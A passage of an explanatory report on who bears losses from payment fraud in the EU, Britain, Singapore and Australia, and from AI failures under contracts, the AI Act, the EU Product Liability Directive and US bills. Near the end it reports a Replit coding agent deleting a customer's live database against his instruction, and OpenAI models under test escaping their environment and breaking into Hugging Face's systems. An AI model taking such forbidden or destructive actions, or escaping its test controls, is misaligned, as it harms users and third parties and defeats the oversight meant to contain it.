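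The loss follows the missing check. Suppose a thief uses stolen card details to buy a €300 phone online:

- If the issuer did not ask for authentication, the issuer bears the €300, and even a careless customer owes nothing.
- If the shop or its acquirer did not accept authentication, that side must repay the issuer.
- If the thief got through the authentication, for instance by tricking the customer into revealing a code, the issuer bears the loss unless it can prove gross negligence.

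This is the logic of the American chip rule, but it is set in law and also covers online payments. Banks may skip the check in some cases, such as small contactless payments or remote payments that their software rates as low-risk. A bank that does so takes on the liability, so it pays if it misjudges the risk.

Banks have sometimes refused refunds by accusing the customer of gross negligence. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Payment services* (2026) describes a Polish woman who was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She typed in her login details and lost about €700. On 15 October 2026 the court ruled that a bank must refund the customer first and may then try to recover the money, but it must prove gross negligence. It can withhold the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those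 grounds to the authorities. The bank now has to sue for the €700, as the customer previously did, and it may decide not to for that sum.

### Fraud with and without strong authentication

The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank collect fraud figures from payment firms across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). According to their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, the fraud rate for card payments within the area in 2024 was twice as high without strong authentication as with it. When the merchant's bank was outside the area, where the law may not require strong authentication, the rate without it was three times as high by value.

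Card fraud cost 3.3 cents per €100 of sales overall, 9.1 cents for remote payments and 0.7 cents for payments in person. The in-person rate was roughly a twentieth of the equivalent rate on America's signature debit networks in 2021, though the two figures cover different years and kinds of card.

Banks choose which payments to exempt from checks, so comparing fraud on checked and unchecked payments does not isolate the effect of the checks. Fraud losses on remote card payments that banks had exempted as low-risk were 8 to 9 cents per €100 in 2024, about the same as on remote payments in general. Either the screening software is poor at picking out safe payments or thieves have learned what it lets through. The data series also begins in 2022, after the requirements took effect, so it cannot show how much they reduced fraud.

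Bank transfers show the opposite pattern, with more fraud among authenticated payments. Banks apply authentication to the riskier transfers, and it does not protect customers whom thieves have persuaded to pay. Such manipulation accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent transfers in 2024, up from 65% in 2023. Total transfer fraud rose 24% to €2.5 billion, while card fraud rose 4% to €1.3 billion.

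Customers bore about 85% of the losses on transfers and 38% of the losses on cards. The card figure is hard to reconcile with a directive that normally limits customers' liability to €50. The EBA and ECB suspect that some countries interpret "authorised" and "gross negligence" in the banks' favour. Irish banks covered more than 80% of card fraud losses, while customers bore most of the losses in Slovakia, Slovenia, Hungary and Lithuania. British customers had a similar problem with disputed cash withdrawals in the 1990s.

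### Britain's equal split

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a thief tricks the customer into making a payment, for example to a fake builder or to an account that a caller controls but claims will protect the customer's savings. British consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023. Many large banks had signed a voluntary refund code, and its members refunded 68% of losses that year, compared with 17% for most other firms. The bank that held the thief's account generally paid nothing.

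Since 7 October 2024 refunds have been compulsory for transfers within Britain. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, sets out the main terms:

1. The sending bank refunds the victim, normally within five business days, and collects half of the refund from the receiving bank.
2. The refund can be up to £85,000 per claim. The sending bank may deduct an excess of up to £100.
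3. The bank can refuse if the customer did not take enough care, for example by ignoring a specific warning. The regulator set this bar at gross negligence.
4. Neither the excess nor the duty of care applies to a customer whose vulnerability made it harder to resist the scam.
5. The victim has 13 months to report the scam.

The rule protects individuals, charities and very small businesses. It excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, transfers between a customer's own accounts, and ordinary disputes over bad goods or workmanship.

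If a customer sends £10,000 to a fake builder, the sending bank can deduct £100 and refund £9,900. The receiving bank contributes half of that refund, £4,950. Both banks had a chance to stop the payment. The sending bank knows the customer's habits and can phone them. The receiving bank opened the thief's account and can see large sums arriving and leaving within minutes.

Splitting refunds equally also weakens each bank's incentive to prevent scams, as Shavell's analysis of divided losses predicts. Suppose a monitoring tool costs the receiving bank £60,000 and would prevent £100,000 of refundable scams. The bank would save only £50,000, so it does not buy the tool. The sending banks could in theory share the cost, but the receiving bank would need to reach agreement with dozens of them. Still, the equal split gives the receiving bank more incentive than it had before October 2024, when the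 tool would have saved it almost nothing.

### What happened after October 2024

Frontier Economics compared the rule's first year with April to December 2023, before firms could have prepared for the final version. For refunds, the comparison period ran until the rule took effect.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scam losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
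| Scam losses per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |

After seasonal adjustment, the value of scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The number of scams rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly because of small purchase scams. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported more scam claims in 2025, but it counts a scam when the bank closes the claim. Investment scams can take 18 months to come to light, so many of those claims involve scams that predate the rule, and the first-year figures are weak evidence about investment scams.

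The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a much higher refund rate, with victims recovering 88% of their losses, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026. That percentage leaves out claims that banks judged ineligible, and only 301,500 of the 438,300 claims were within the rule's scope. The 65% figure is closer to a victim's actual chances. Refund rates also varied by firm, from 21% to 94%, although differences in record-keeping explain some of the gap.

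Receiving banks changed most. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming scam money cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23% at most, and some not at all. Many firms bought or built systems to detect mule accounts, which thieves use to collect and move stolen money. One firm outside the old voluntary code said its potential refund bill had prompted a review led by its chief executive. It added payment holds and checks on incoming money, and its losses were about 50% below its forecast.

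Some of that pattern would have appeared without any rule, because a firm tends to look better after an unusually bad nine months. But the worst firms had been receiving 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their payments, as the best, and bad luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. The best evidence that the rule mattered is what firms reported. Those outside the code, which had the most new liability, reported the largest changes, and those inside it pointed to their work on incoming payments, where their liability was also new.

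The regulator had also tried publicity, publishing rankings from October 2023 of how well large banks handled scams. Firms used them to compare themselves with rivals, but Frontier Economics found little sign that the rankings changed fraud controls or drove customers away. The rankings relied on customers to act, and few choose a bank by its scam record, whereas browser vendors act on what they find in certificate logs.

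### Singapore's ordered rule

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, assigns losses according to which firm failed in its duties instead of splitting them by formula. The telecom regulator, IMDA, wrote it with the central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS). The framework covers phishing that leads to payments the customer did not authorise (IMDA, *Shared Responsibility Framework for Phishing Scams*, 2023).

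Suppose a text message appears to come from a customer's bank. The customer types their login details into a fake site, and a thief takes S$20,000. The regulators call their method a "waterfall":

1. If the bank broke one of its duties, it pays the full S$20,000. It must, for example, send an alert when money leaves the account and offer a way to freeze the account at any hour.
2. If the bank met its duties but the mobile operator broke one, the operator pays the full amount. Operators must block messages from unauthorised senders that use an organisation's name, and filter out known scam links.
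3. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss, though they can still take a complaint further.

The bank comes first because it is the last barrier before the money leaves. The Asian Banker's *MAS and IMDA consult on shared framework against phishing* describes telecom operators as having a supporting role, since they carry the text messages that banks use for official notices. When the regulators proposed the framework, they knew of no other country that made telecom firms share scam losses, Malay Mail (2023) reported. After consultation, they added a duty for banks to watch for suspicious transactions, according to Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* (2024).

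Like the card networks' breach assessments, this framework is a negligence rule that uses a checklist as its standard of care. The first firm in line that misses a duty bears the whole loss, so the loss is not split as it is in Britain. But an operator that let a scam text through pays nothing if the bank also missed a duty, so the operator has less incentive to meet its own duties when banks often miss theirs. A checklist can also go out of date, and the framework gives a firm no financial reason to do more than the checklist requires.

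Singapore's framework consists of guidelines, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024) says the regulators "expect" firms to bear the losses. The framework also excludes scams in which the customer made the payment. This category grew fastest in Europe, and the British rule was written to cover it.

### The new EU regulation

The EU's Payment Services Regulation was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Negotiators reached a deal in November 2025, and the Council adopted it on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The rules would apply about 21 months after publication (Ecovis, *RegRally Insights*, 2026), so probably not before autumn 2028.

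The regulation gives tricked customers a narrower right than Britain does. If a fraudster posed as the bank, the bank must refund the whole loss within 15 business days, provided the customer reports the fraud to the police and tells the bank (Taylor Wessing, 2025). For other scams, the bank pays if it lacked suitable fraud controls. It must also check that a recipient's name matches the account number, and bears the loss if that check fails.

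Banks gain a new claim against online platforms. According to Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough*, a platform must reimburse a bank that has refunded a customer if someone reported the fraudulent content and the platform failed to remove it. René Repasi, who led the work in Parliament, called this "a win for the Parliament" in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. According to Freshfields, the victory was smaller, because negotiators dropped wider liability for technology firms and kept only this right of recourse against services that host illegal content. Very large platforms and search engines also have duties of conduct.

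Suppose a platform carries an advertisement for a fake investment fund and leaves it up after a bank reports it on Monday. On Thursday a bank customer sees the advertisement and sends the fund €20,000. If the customer's bank had good fraud controls, it owes no refund. The platform then seems to owe nothing either, because only a bank that has refunded a customer can claim against it. Losses from before Monday's report cannot lead to a claim. A platform can therefore avoid this liability by removing whatever banks report, without checking its advertisers.

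The table shows who would bear the loss in three common cases.

| | Thief uses stolen login details | Caller posing as the bank persuades the customer to pay | Online advertisement persuades the customer to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | Customer's bank | Both banks equally | Both banks equally |
| **Singapore** | Bank, then mobile operator, then customer | Customer | Customer |
| **EU, under the new regulation** | Customer's bank | Customer's bank | Customer, unless the bank lacked fraud controls |

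### Australia's framework

Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework Act in February 2025. The act lets the government require whole industries to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, with banks, telecom firms and digital platforms to be covered first. Fines can exceed A$50 million. Victims have no automatic right to a refund, but they can seek compensation from a firm that broke these rules, first by complaining to the firm and then through an outside dispute scheme.

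This system covers more of the chain than the other three. It sets no fixed split of losses like Britain's or fixed order of liability like Singapore's, so when a bank, a telecom operator and a platform have all failed, someone has to weigh their faults case by case. As under Article 13 of eIDAS, victims must show what went wrong inside a company they cannot inspect. The duties apply to an industry only once the government has designated it, and the detail depends on industry codes.

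### Careless customers, false claims and small firms

Opponents of compulsory refunds predicted that customers would stop taking care. British banks rejected only about 3% of claims by value for lack of care, but this is weak evidence that customers were careful, because banks told Frontier Economics that the exception is hard to use even when they think a customer was reckless. A more helpful survey from January 2025 found that only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed and only half of scam victims asked for a refund. People are unlikely to grow careless because of a rule they have not heard of, though this could change as more of them learn about it.

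British banks used to object to refunding cash withdrawals because customers could make false claims. In the first year of the new rule, banks rejected 0.5% of claims by value as customer fraud. Some firms suspect more fraud than they can prove. A false claim needs an accomplice with a bank account, which leaves a trail, but two determined people could still profit.

Smaller payment firms said refund costs could drive them out of the market or deter new entrants. So far there is no clear evidence of either. Refund costs fell, or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, at most firms for which Frontier Economics had figures. Three firms had larger increases, the largest at 2.6% of revenue. Firms outside the voluntary code also tended to have the highest fraud rates, so some of the cost they now bear previously fell on victims. One year is too short to rule out firms leaving the market, and a single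 £85,000 claim matters far more to a start-up than to a large bank.

### Fraud that moves elsewhere

The most serious objection is that fraud may have moved elsewhere. Losses on scam payments sent abroad, which the British rule excludes, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but they had been climbing since early 2023, and most of them are already counted in the figures that show a 21% fall.

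Scams fell by £73 million, while banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, leaving a gain of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused the whole £39 million rise in payments abroad, and scams that take longer to surface fell in line with the rest, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still expects a net benefit, because scams would probably have grown without the rule. That is plausible, but nobody can measure it. The evidence that liability changed banks' behaviour is much stronger than the evidence that it left Britain better off in the first year.

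The rule also charges nothing to the firms through which many scams reach victims. About 69% of British scams by number, and 30% by value, start on online platforms. Calls and texts account for 12% by number but 31% by value. The Payment Systems Regulator says in *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* that technology and telecom firms must play their part, and promises data by the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use. Its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the refund rule for December.

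## AI models and deployers, 2022 to 2026: what contracts and laws say about who pays

Liability for AI failures has a gap like the one that spares online platforms from paying for scams in Britain, and contracts create much of it. The company that sells an AI product usually deals with the victim, but the model maker's terms limit how much of the loss the seller can recover from the model maker. No organization sets rules for the whole AI supply chain, as card networks and browser vendors do in their industries, and few laws yet address it directly.

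### Warranties, caps and indemnities

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that build on its Claude models. Anthropic supplies the models "as is" and does not promise that their output is accurate. Each side's liability is capped at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and neither side can claim lost profits. The cap also covers negligence and strict product liability. The customer must decide whether an output suits its purpose, and must tell its own users to check factual statements before relying on them. Unlike the conditions in certificate authorities' relying-party agreements, this warning reaches users through the customer, so they may at least see it.

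OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 is slightly more generous. OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, but a wrong answer would rarely break that promise, because the agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Liability is again capped at 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If OpenAI breaks its security or confidentiality promises, the customer can claim lost profits, up to the same cap. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, summarizes a version dated 1 January 2026 with the same 12-month cap. For free Google Cloud services, the limit is $5,000, according to the clause ConductAtlas (2026) quotes.

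None of these caps applies to indemnities, which are promises to cover outsiders' claims against the other party. Model makers indemnify customers against copyright and other intellectual property claims. Customers indemnify model makers against claims that arise from the customers' own conduct. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to the data they supply or to uses that break Anthropic's policies. OpenAI's customers must also cover any claim related to the applications they build.

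Suppose a software company pays a model maker $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year, and uses the model in a customer-service assistant that it sells to banks. The table shows how the clauses apply to a $2 million loss.

| What happens | Contract with Anthropic | Contract with OpenAI, May 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant misstates loan terms, and the company has to compensate a bank | Company recovers between $0 and $120,000 | Company recovers between $0 and $120,000, or more if OpenAI was grossly negligent |
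| An author wins a copyright claim against the company over the assistant's output | Anthropic pays $2 million, unless an exclusion applies | OpenAI pays $2 million, unless an exclusion applies |
| A user makes the assistant do something the model maker forbids, and the victim sues the model maker | Company pays $2 million | Company pays $2 million |
| A victim sues the model maker over an assistant that broke none of its rules | Anthropic pays, unless the claim relates to data that the company or its users supplied | Company pays $2 million |

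In the first row, the company recovers at most 6% of its loss and may well recover nothing. "As is" terms make it hard to show that the model maker broke the contract, and the model maker could argue that a payment to a bank is an indirect loss, which both contracts exclude. The cap is also lower for customers who spend less, so a start-up that spends $100 a month on the same model could recover at most $1,200, whatever harm the model caused.

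The last row is less certain than it looks. Anthropic could argue that almost any claim relates to the customer's data, because everything a model writes responds to something a user typed. OpenAI's clause seems to make the customer pay even when the fault lies in the model, but courts in many American states will not apply an indemnity to the negligence of the firm it protects unless the wording is clear. Large customers can also negotiate better terms, which rarely become public.

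### Why copyright is different

Copyright was the one risk that model makers agreed to cover without a cap. In response to customers' worries about being sued, Microsoft promised in September 2023 to defend commercial customers of its Copilot assistants and pay any judgment (Campus Technology, *Microsoft Announces New Generative AI Copyright Commitment*, 2023). Google Cloud gives two indemnities, one for the data it trained its models on and one for what they generate. Only the model maker chose the training data, so it is the least-cost avoider for at least that part of the risk. It can also estimate the risk better than its customers. A more commercial explanation for the indemnities is that companies were refusing to buy until someone covered them.

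The cover comes with conditions that work much like the card networks' security standard. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, a customer loses the indemnity for output if it:

- knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe
- switched off or ignored OpenAI's filters or citation features
- altered the output or combined it with other firms' products
- had no right to use the material it fed in
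- faces a trademark claim over its use of the output in trade
- took the output from a third party's offering.

Microsoft's copyright commitment covers customers of its more configurable services only if they have put in place every safeguard listed in its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. According to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, a customer who connects an outside model to Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building assistants, loses cover for that model's output unless the model runs in Microsoft's own Azure OpenAI service with the required safeguards. Google covers only generally available versions of its foundation models, and OpenAI excludes beta services. A firm that combines several suppliers' products, as most integrators do, therefore has the most gaps in its cover.

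AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text, have increased customers' responsibilities under these contracts. OpenAI's November terms make users responsible for supervising agents and for what agents do on their behalf, including purchases. According to ConductAtlas, in October 2026 Google extended the indemnity its customers give it to cover breaches involving AI agents.

These clauses bind only the firms that agreed to them. If a bank's customer loses money because of the assistant, the cap does not limit what they can recover from the model maker, but they need a law that gives them a claim.

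### The AI Act's rules for the supply chain

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets safety duties for firms that make or use AI, but gives victims no right to compensation. Most of its heavier duties concern high-risk systems, such as tools for choosing job applicants. These duties fall mainly on the "provider", the firm that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must manage risks, write technical documentation and have the system assessed before selling it. A deployer has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people supervise the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

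Under Article 25, another firm takes over the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

1. It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer that sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants changes the chatbot's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then give the employer the information and technical access it needs, unless that provider had clearly ruled out turning the chatbot into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer with a provider's duties and little help in meeting them. Suppliers of components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing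 with its provider on the information and assistance they will give.

Makers of foundation models have separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025. They must give firms that build on a model enough documentation to understand its abilities and limits and to comply with the Act themselves. The documentation must cover, among other things, the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, size, forms of input and output, and training data. Signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice promised to answer requests for this information within 14 days in normal circumstances. Makers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

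A firm that retrains someone else's model seldom counts as a model maker. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the firm would have to use more than 10²⁵, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. A firm that passes the threshold has duties only for the changes it made.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on model makers. The high-risk duties were due to start on the same day, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that an "omnibus" package of amendments has since cut back the Act and delayed a core part of it. Until the high-risk duties apply, Article 25 shifts very few duties from one firm to another.

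### The withdrawn liability directive

The Commission meant a second law to deal with compensation. Its AI liability directive, proposed in September 2022, would have left national law to decide what counted as fault and as damage, and would have made fault easier to connect to harm. Take an applicant whom a hiring tool ranked last. Under the proposal, the claim would have gone roughly like this:

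1. The applicant asks the firm for evidence about the tool. If it refuses, a court can order it to disclose the evidence, and can presume that it was careless if it disobeys.
2. Otherwise the applicant proves carelessness, for example that the employer had nobody supervising the tool although the AI Act required it.
3. The applicant shows that this probably affected the ranking, and that the ranking cost them the job.
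4. The court presumes that the carelessness caused the ranking, and the firm can try to prove otherwise.

Article 13 of eIDAS does the reverse, presuming fault and leaving the victim to prove causation. The difference makes sense because a certificate authority's mistake usually leaves a false certificate as evidence, while nobody may be able to explain why a model ranked one person below another. But the AI proposal would still have required victims to identify a specific failing inside a firm they could not inspect.

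The proposal mattered most for people who lost money without being injured, because countries that compensate pure economic loss could have applied the presumption to their claims. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU did keep its 1985 rules on defective products, and it updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new version, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, takes effect on 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

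The directive settles a dispute among lawyers by naming software as a product, whether it runs on a user's device or as a cloud service. Its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside any business activity. Januschewsky (2026) warns in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian small-business owner's guide to the new rules, that someone who rebuilds an open-source project and sells it should expect to count as its manufacturer. A tax adviser who only uses ChatGPT to draft letters should not count as a manufacturer, but is still liable under ordinary law for mistakes in them.

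The directive applies only to products that reach the market from that date, so the old law still covers a model released in November 2026. A large enough update might count as a new product.

It is also unclear how far the new directive covers what an AI system tells people. Its preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the Court of Justice of the EU held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though its column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine, its maker will cite this case, and the patient will reply that the software that generated the answer was defective. No court has settled the point under the new directive.

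### Component makers, joint liability and proof

Both the maker of a defective component and the maker of the finished product are liable. Suppose a company builds a home heating controller on a foundation model. The controller overheats a boiler, and the fire causes €400,000 of damage to a house and €30,000 of harm to its owner's health.

The owner can claim all €430,000 from the controller's maker. If a defect in the model made the controller defective, the owner can instead claim the whole sum from the model maker, because the two makers are jointly liable. The model maker is not liable if the defect came from the controller's design or from instructions that the controller's maker gave. Many of these cases will therefore centre on whether the fault lay in the model or in how someone used it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the owner can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's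 representative in the EU.

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive eases this in several ways:

- Once the claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or plainly malfunctioned in ordinary use.
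- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The AI Act may help victims through the rule on breached safety requirements, which would also make it easier to sue a firm that becomes a provider under Article 25.

### Disclaimers and recourse

A manufacturer cannot exclude or limit its liability to the injured person by contract, so a notice that users should check every answer does not defeat the homeowner's claim. A firm that has paid can claim from others in the chain under national law, but the directive does not generally override the terms those firms have agreed with each other. It expressly allows a manufacturer to waive its claim against a small software supplier.

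In the heating example, how the two firms split the €430,000 may depend on which one the homeowner sues. Suppose the controller's maker pays €50,000 a year for the model. If it compensates the homeowner, a 12-month cap would limit what it recovers from the model maker to €50,000, leaving it to bear the other €380,000. If the homeowner sues the model maker instead, the model maker cannot use the cap against the homeowner. But if its contract includes an indemnity like OpenAI's, it could try to recover the whole €430,000 from the controller's maker. The directive gives the homeowner two firms to collect from, and the contract may put nearly all of the cost on the smaller one. It is untested whether European courts will enforce such standard terms against the smaller firm.

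### What the directive leaves out

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. Property used exclusively for business and data used for professional purposes do not count. Under the preamble, pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not create liability on their own. A homeowner injured when their house burns down can recover the resulting lost earnings, but a bank customer who loses €50,000 through a chatbot's bad advice has no claim, and neither does the rejected job applicant.

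This leaves out the kinds of loss that false certificates and stolen card numbers mostly caused, and many of the kinds that AI products in offices and banks are likely to cause. Victims of these losses have to rely on contract or on national negligence law, where they must generally prove fault without the help the withdrawn directive would have given.

Germany's parliament passed its law implementing the directive on 8 October 2026, and the law appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. In Austria, Januschewsky reports, consultation on the justice ministry's draft closed on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not sent parliament a bill. A directive binds governments, so an Austrian victim cannot rely on it directly against a company. Until the new act passes, Austrian courts would have to interpret their 1988 law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording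 permits. A victim who loses out because of the delay may have a claim against the state.

### Parliament's argument in October 2026

On 22 October 2026 the parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, split over whether to bring AI liability rules back. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called their withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. She wants an act that also covers the testing and development of models.

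Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who led Parliament's work on the omnibus package, answered that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had made a similar argument at a summit in Dublin the week before.

Van Sparrentak's charger is a weak example, because from 9 December the same law covers chargers and AI systems that start fires. Her point about testing is stronger. The directive covers products that a firm has put on the market or into service, so it would hardly cover harm done by a model still under test, as in the hacking incidents of 2026. Kokalari's argument is a reasonable case for waiting, since nobody can judge duties that have not started. But the AI Act works through supervision and fines, which do not compensate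 a company that a model broke into.

The dispute only partly follows party lines. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI policy, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German member of Kokalari's centre-right group, is among those who have pointed to gaps in the law. Stanciuc reports that even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

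### Model makers as component suppliers in the United States

American victims mostly depend on state negligence and product liability law, and courts there have long had to decide when the maker of a part is liable for the finished product. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of that law, a component's seller is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the seller substantially participated in building it into the product and that integration made the product defective.

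The rule protects firms that sell general-purpose materials. DuPont sold Teflon to a small company, Vitek, which used it in jaw implants that broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont. In 1996 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit ruled for DuPont, because Teflon was safe for many uses and Vitek had designed the implant. Judges in such cases reasoned that a supplier of raw materials cannot be expected to become an expert in everything its customers make.

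A model maker would compare itself to DuPont. It sells one model for thousands of uses, its terms tell customers to test outputs for their own purposes, and those customers know far more than it does about banking or medicine. On that view, the integrator is responsible for a wrong answer in a badly designed product.

Unlike DuPont, a model maker stays involved with its product after supplying it. It usually runs the model on its own computers, changes it from time to time and can cut off a customer who misuses it. It may also help large customers adapt the model, which begins to resemble substantial participation. A flaw that appears in every product built on a model, such as a tendency to encourage self-harm, would be easier to call a defect in the component itself. An occasional wrong answer is harder to classify, because every model sometimes gives wrong answers.

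The closest test so far came from Florida, where a mother sued the chatbot company Character Technologies and Google over her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to dismiss the claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because the mother had alleged that it substantially participated in integrating its models into the chatbot app. The judge also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it, a distinction similar to the one the EU draws between software and information. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the component claim never reached a verdict. The case is also a poor guide to the position of an ordinary customer who buys access to a model online, because Google had unusually close ties to Character Technologies.

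The law on component makers' liability will seldom help someone who has lost only money, because product liability in most states covers only injury and damage to property other than the product itself. The banks' claims against Schnucks failed for much the same reason.

### California's rule on autonomous AI

Since 1 January 2026, under California's Assembly Bill 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new claim, so the victim must still prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for liability. The defendant can still argue that its conduct did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was at fault.

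An employer sued over its hiring tool therefore cannot argue that the software made the decision by itself, but it can argue that the tool's maker was careless. The law leaves the loss with the people and companies involved but does not specify how they should divide it.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced in 2025 by the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would go much further. It would let victims sue an AI system's developer in federal court on any of four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Liability for such a defect would be strict, even if the victim had no contract with the developer. The bill also covers financial and reputational injury, which the European directive leaves out.

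A claimant alleging a defective design would normally have to prove that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative. This could be difficult with a foundation model, because few outsiders know what another way of training it would have cost or achieved. The court could infer a defect without proof of a specific fault if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident. Breaking a safety regulation would establish a defect, but a model that complied could still be found defective.

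A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Otherwise it would mostly act as a guarantor for the developer. Suppose a bank buys a customer-service assistant from a software company, and the assistant's bad advice costs a customer $50,000. If the software company is in court and able to pay, the judge would have to release the bank. If the software company is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the bank would owe whatever the company would have owed, and could try to recover that money and its legal costs from the company. Like an acquirer that has to answer for a bankrupt shop, the bank would have good reason to check its supplier's finances before signing a contract.

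The bill would also bar developers from putting terms in their contracts with deployers that waive rights or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm under the Act, and courts could not enforce such terms. This could threaten the 12-month caps and the clauses that send disputes to private arbitration. The bill does not define "unreasonably", so a court would have to decide whether a $120,000 cap on a $2 million loss is unreasonable.

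The draft bill is unclear in several places. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, produces or owns an AI system, which would usually include both the model maker and the integrator, but it has no rule for dividing a loss between two developers. Where a developer and a deployer are both at fault, each is "jointly and severally liable" for the portion it caused, although that phrase normally means that each owes the whole loss. The bill also mentions harm to businesses, but lists only government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals as able to sue.

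### Illinois and catastrophic harm

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead protect developers of frontier models from some lawsuits over "critical harms". The bill defines frontier models as those trained with more than $100 million of computing power. A harm is critical if it kills or seriously injures 100 or more people, damages property to the value of $1 billion or more, or involves someone using AI to make a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon. To qualify, a developer must not have acted intentionally or recklessly, and must have published safety and transparency reports (Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026)).

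OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026, saying the approach focuses on the most serious risks while still letting people and small businesses use the technology. One of its representatives warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". The bill's protection would lapse if Congress passed an overlapping law.

A developer that was careless but not reckless, and had published its reports, would thus be shielded from liability after a disaster. If its model seriously injured 99 people, ordinary negligence law would apply, but a 100th serious injury could cross the threshold and end the claims. The Illinois bill would excuse harm too large for most firms to pay for, unlike Visa's breach programme, which excuses small thefts.

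## AI agents that caused losses, 2025 to 2026: claims, payment disputes and insurance

AI agents have not yet caused a loss close to the thresholds in the Illinois bill, and the best-known cases have ended without a judgment on who should pay. In July 2025, a coding agent sold by the software company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, after he had told it not to change anything. Lemkin restored the data, and Replit's chief executive apologised and offered him a refund. A refund is about the most a customer could claim under the model makers' 12-month caps.

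### What the Hugging Face break-in cost

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

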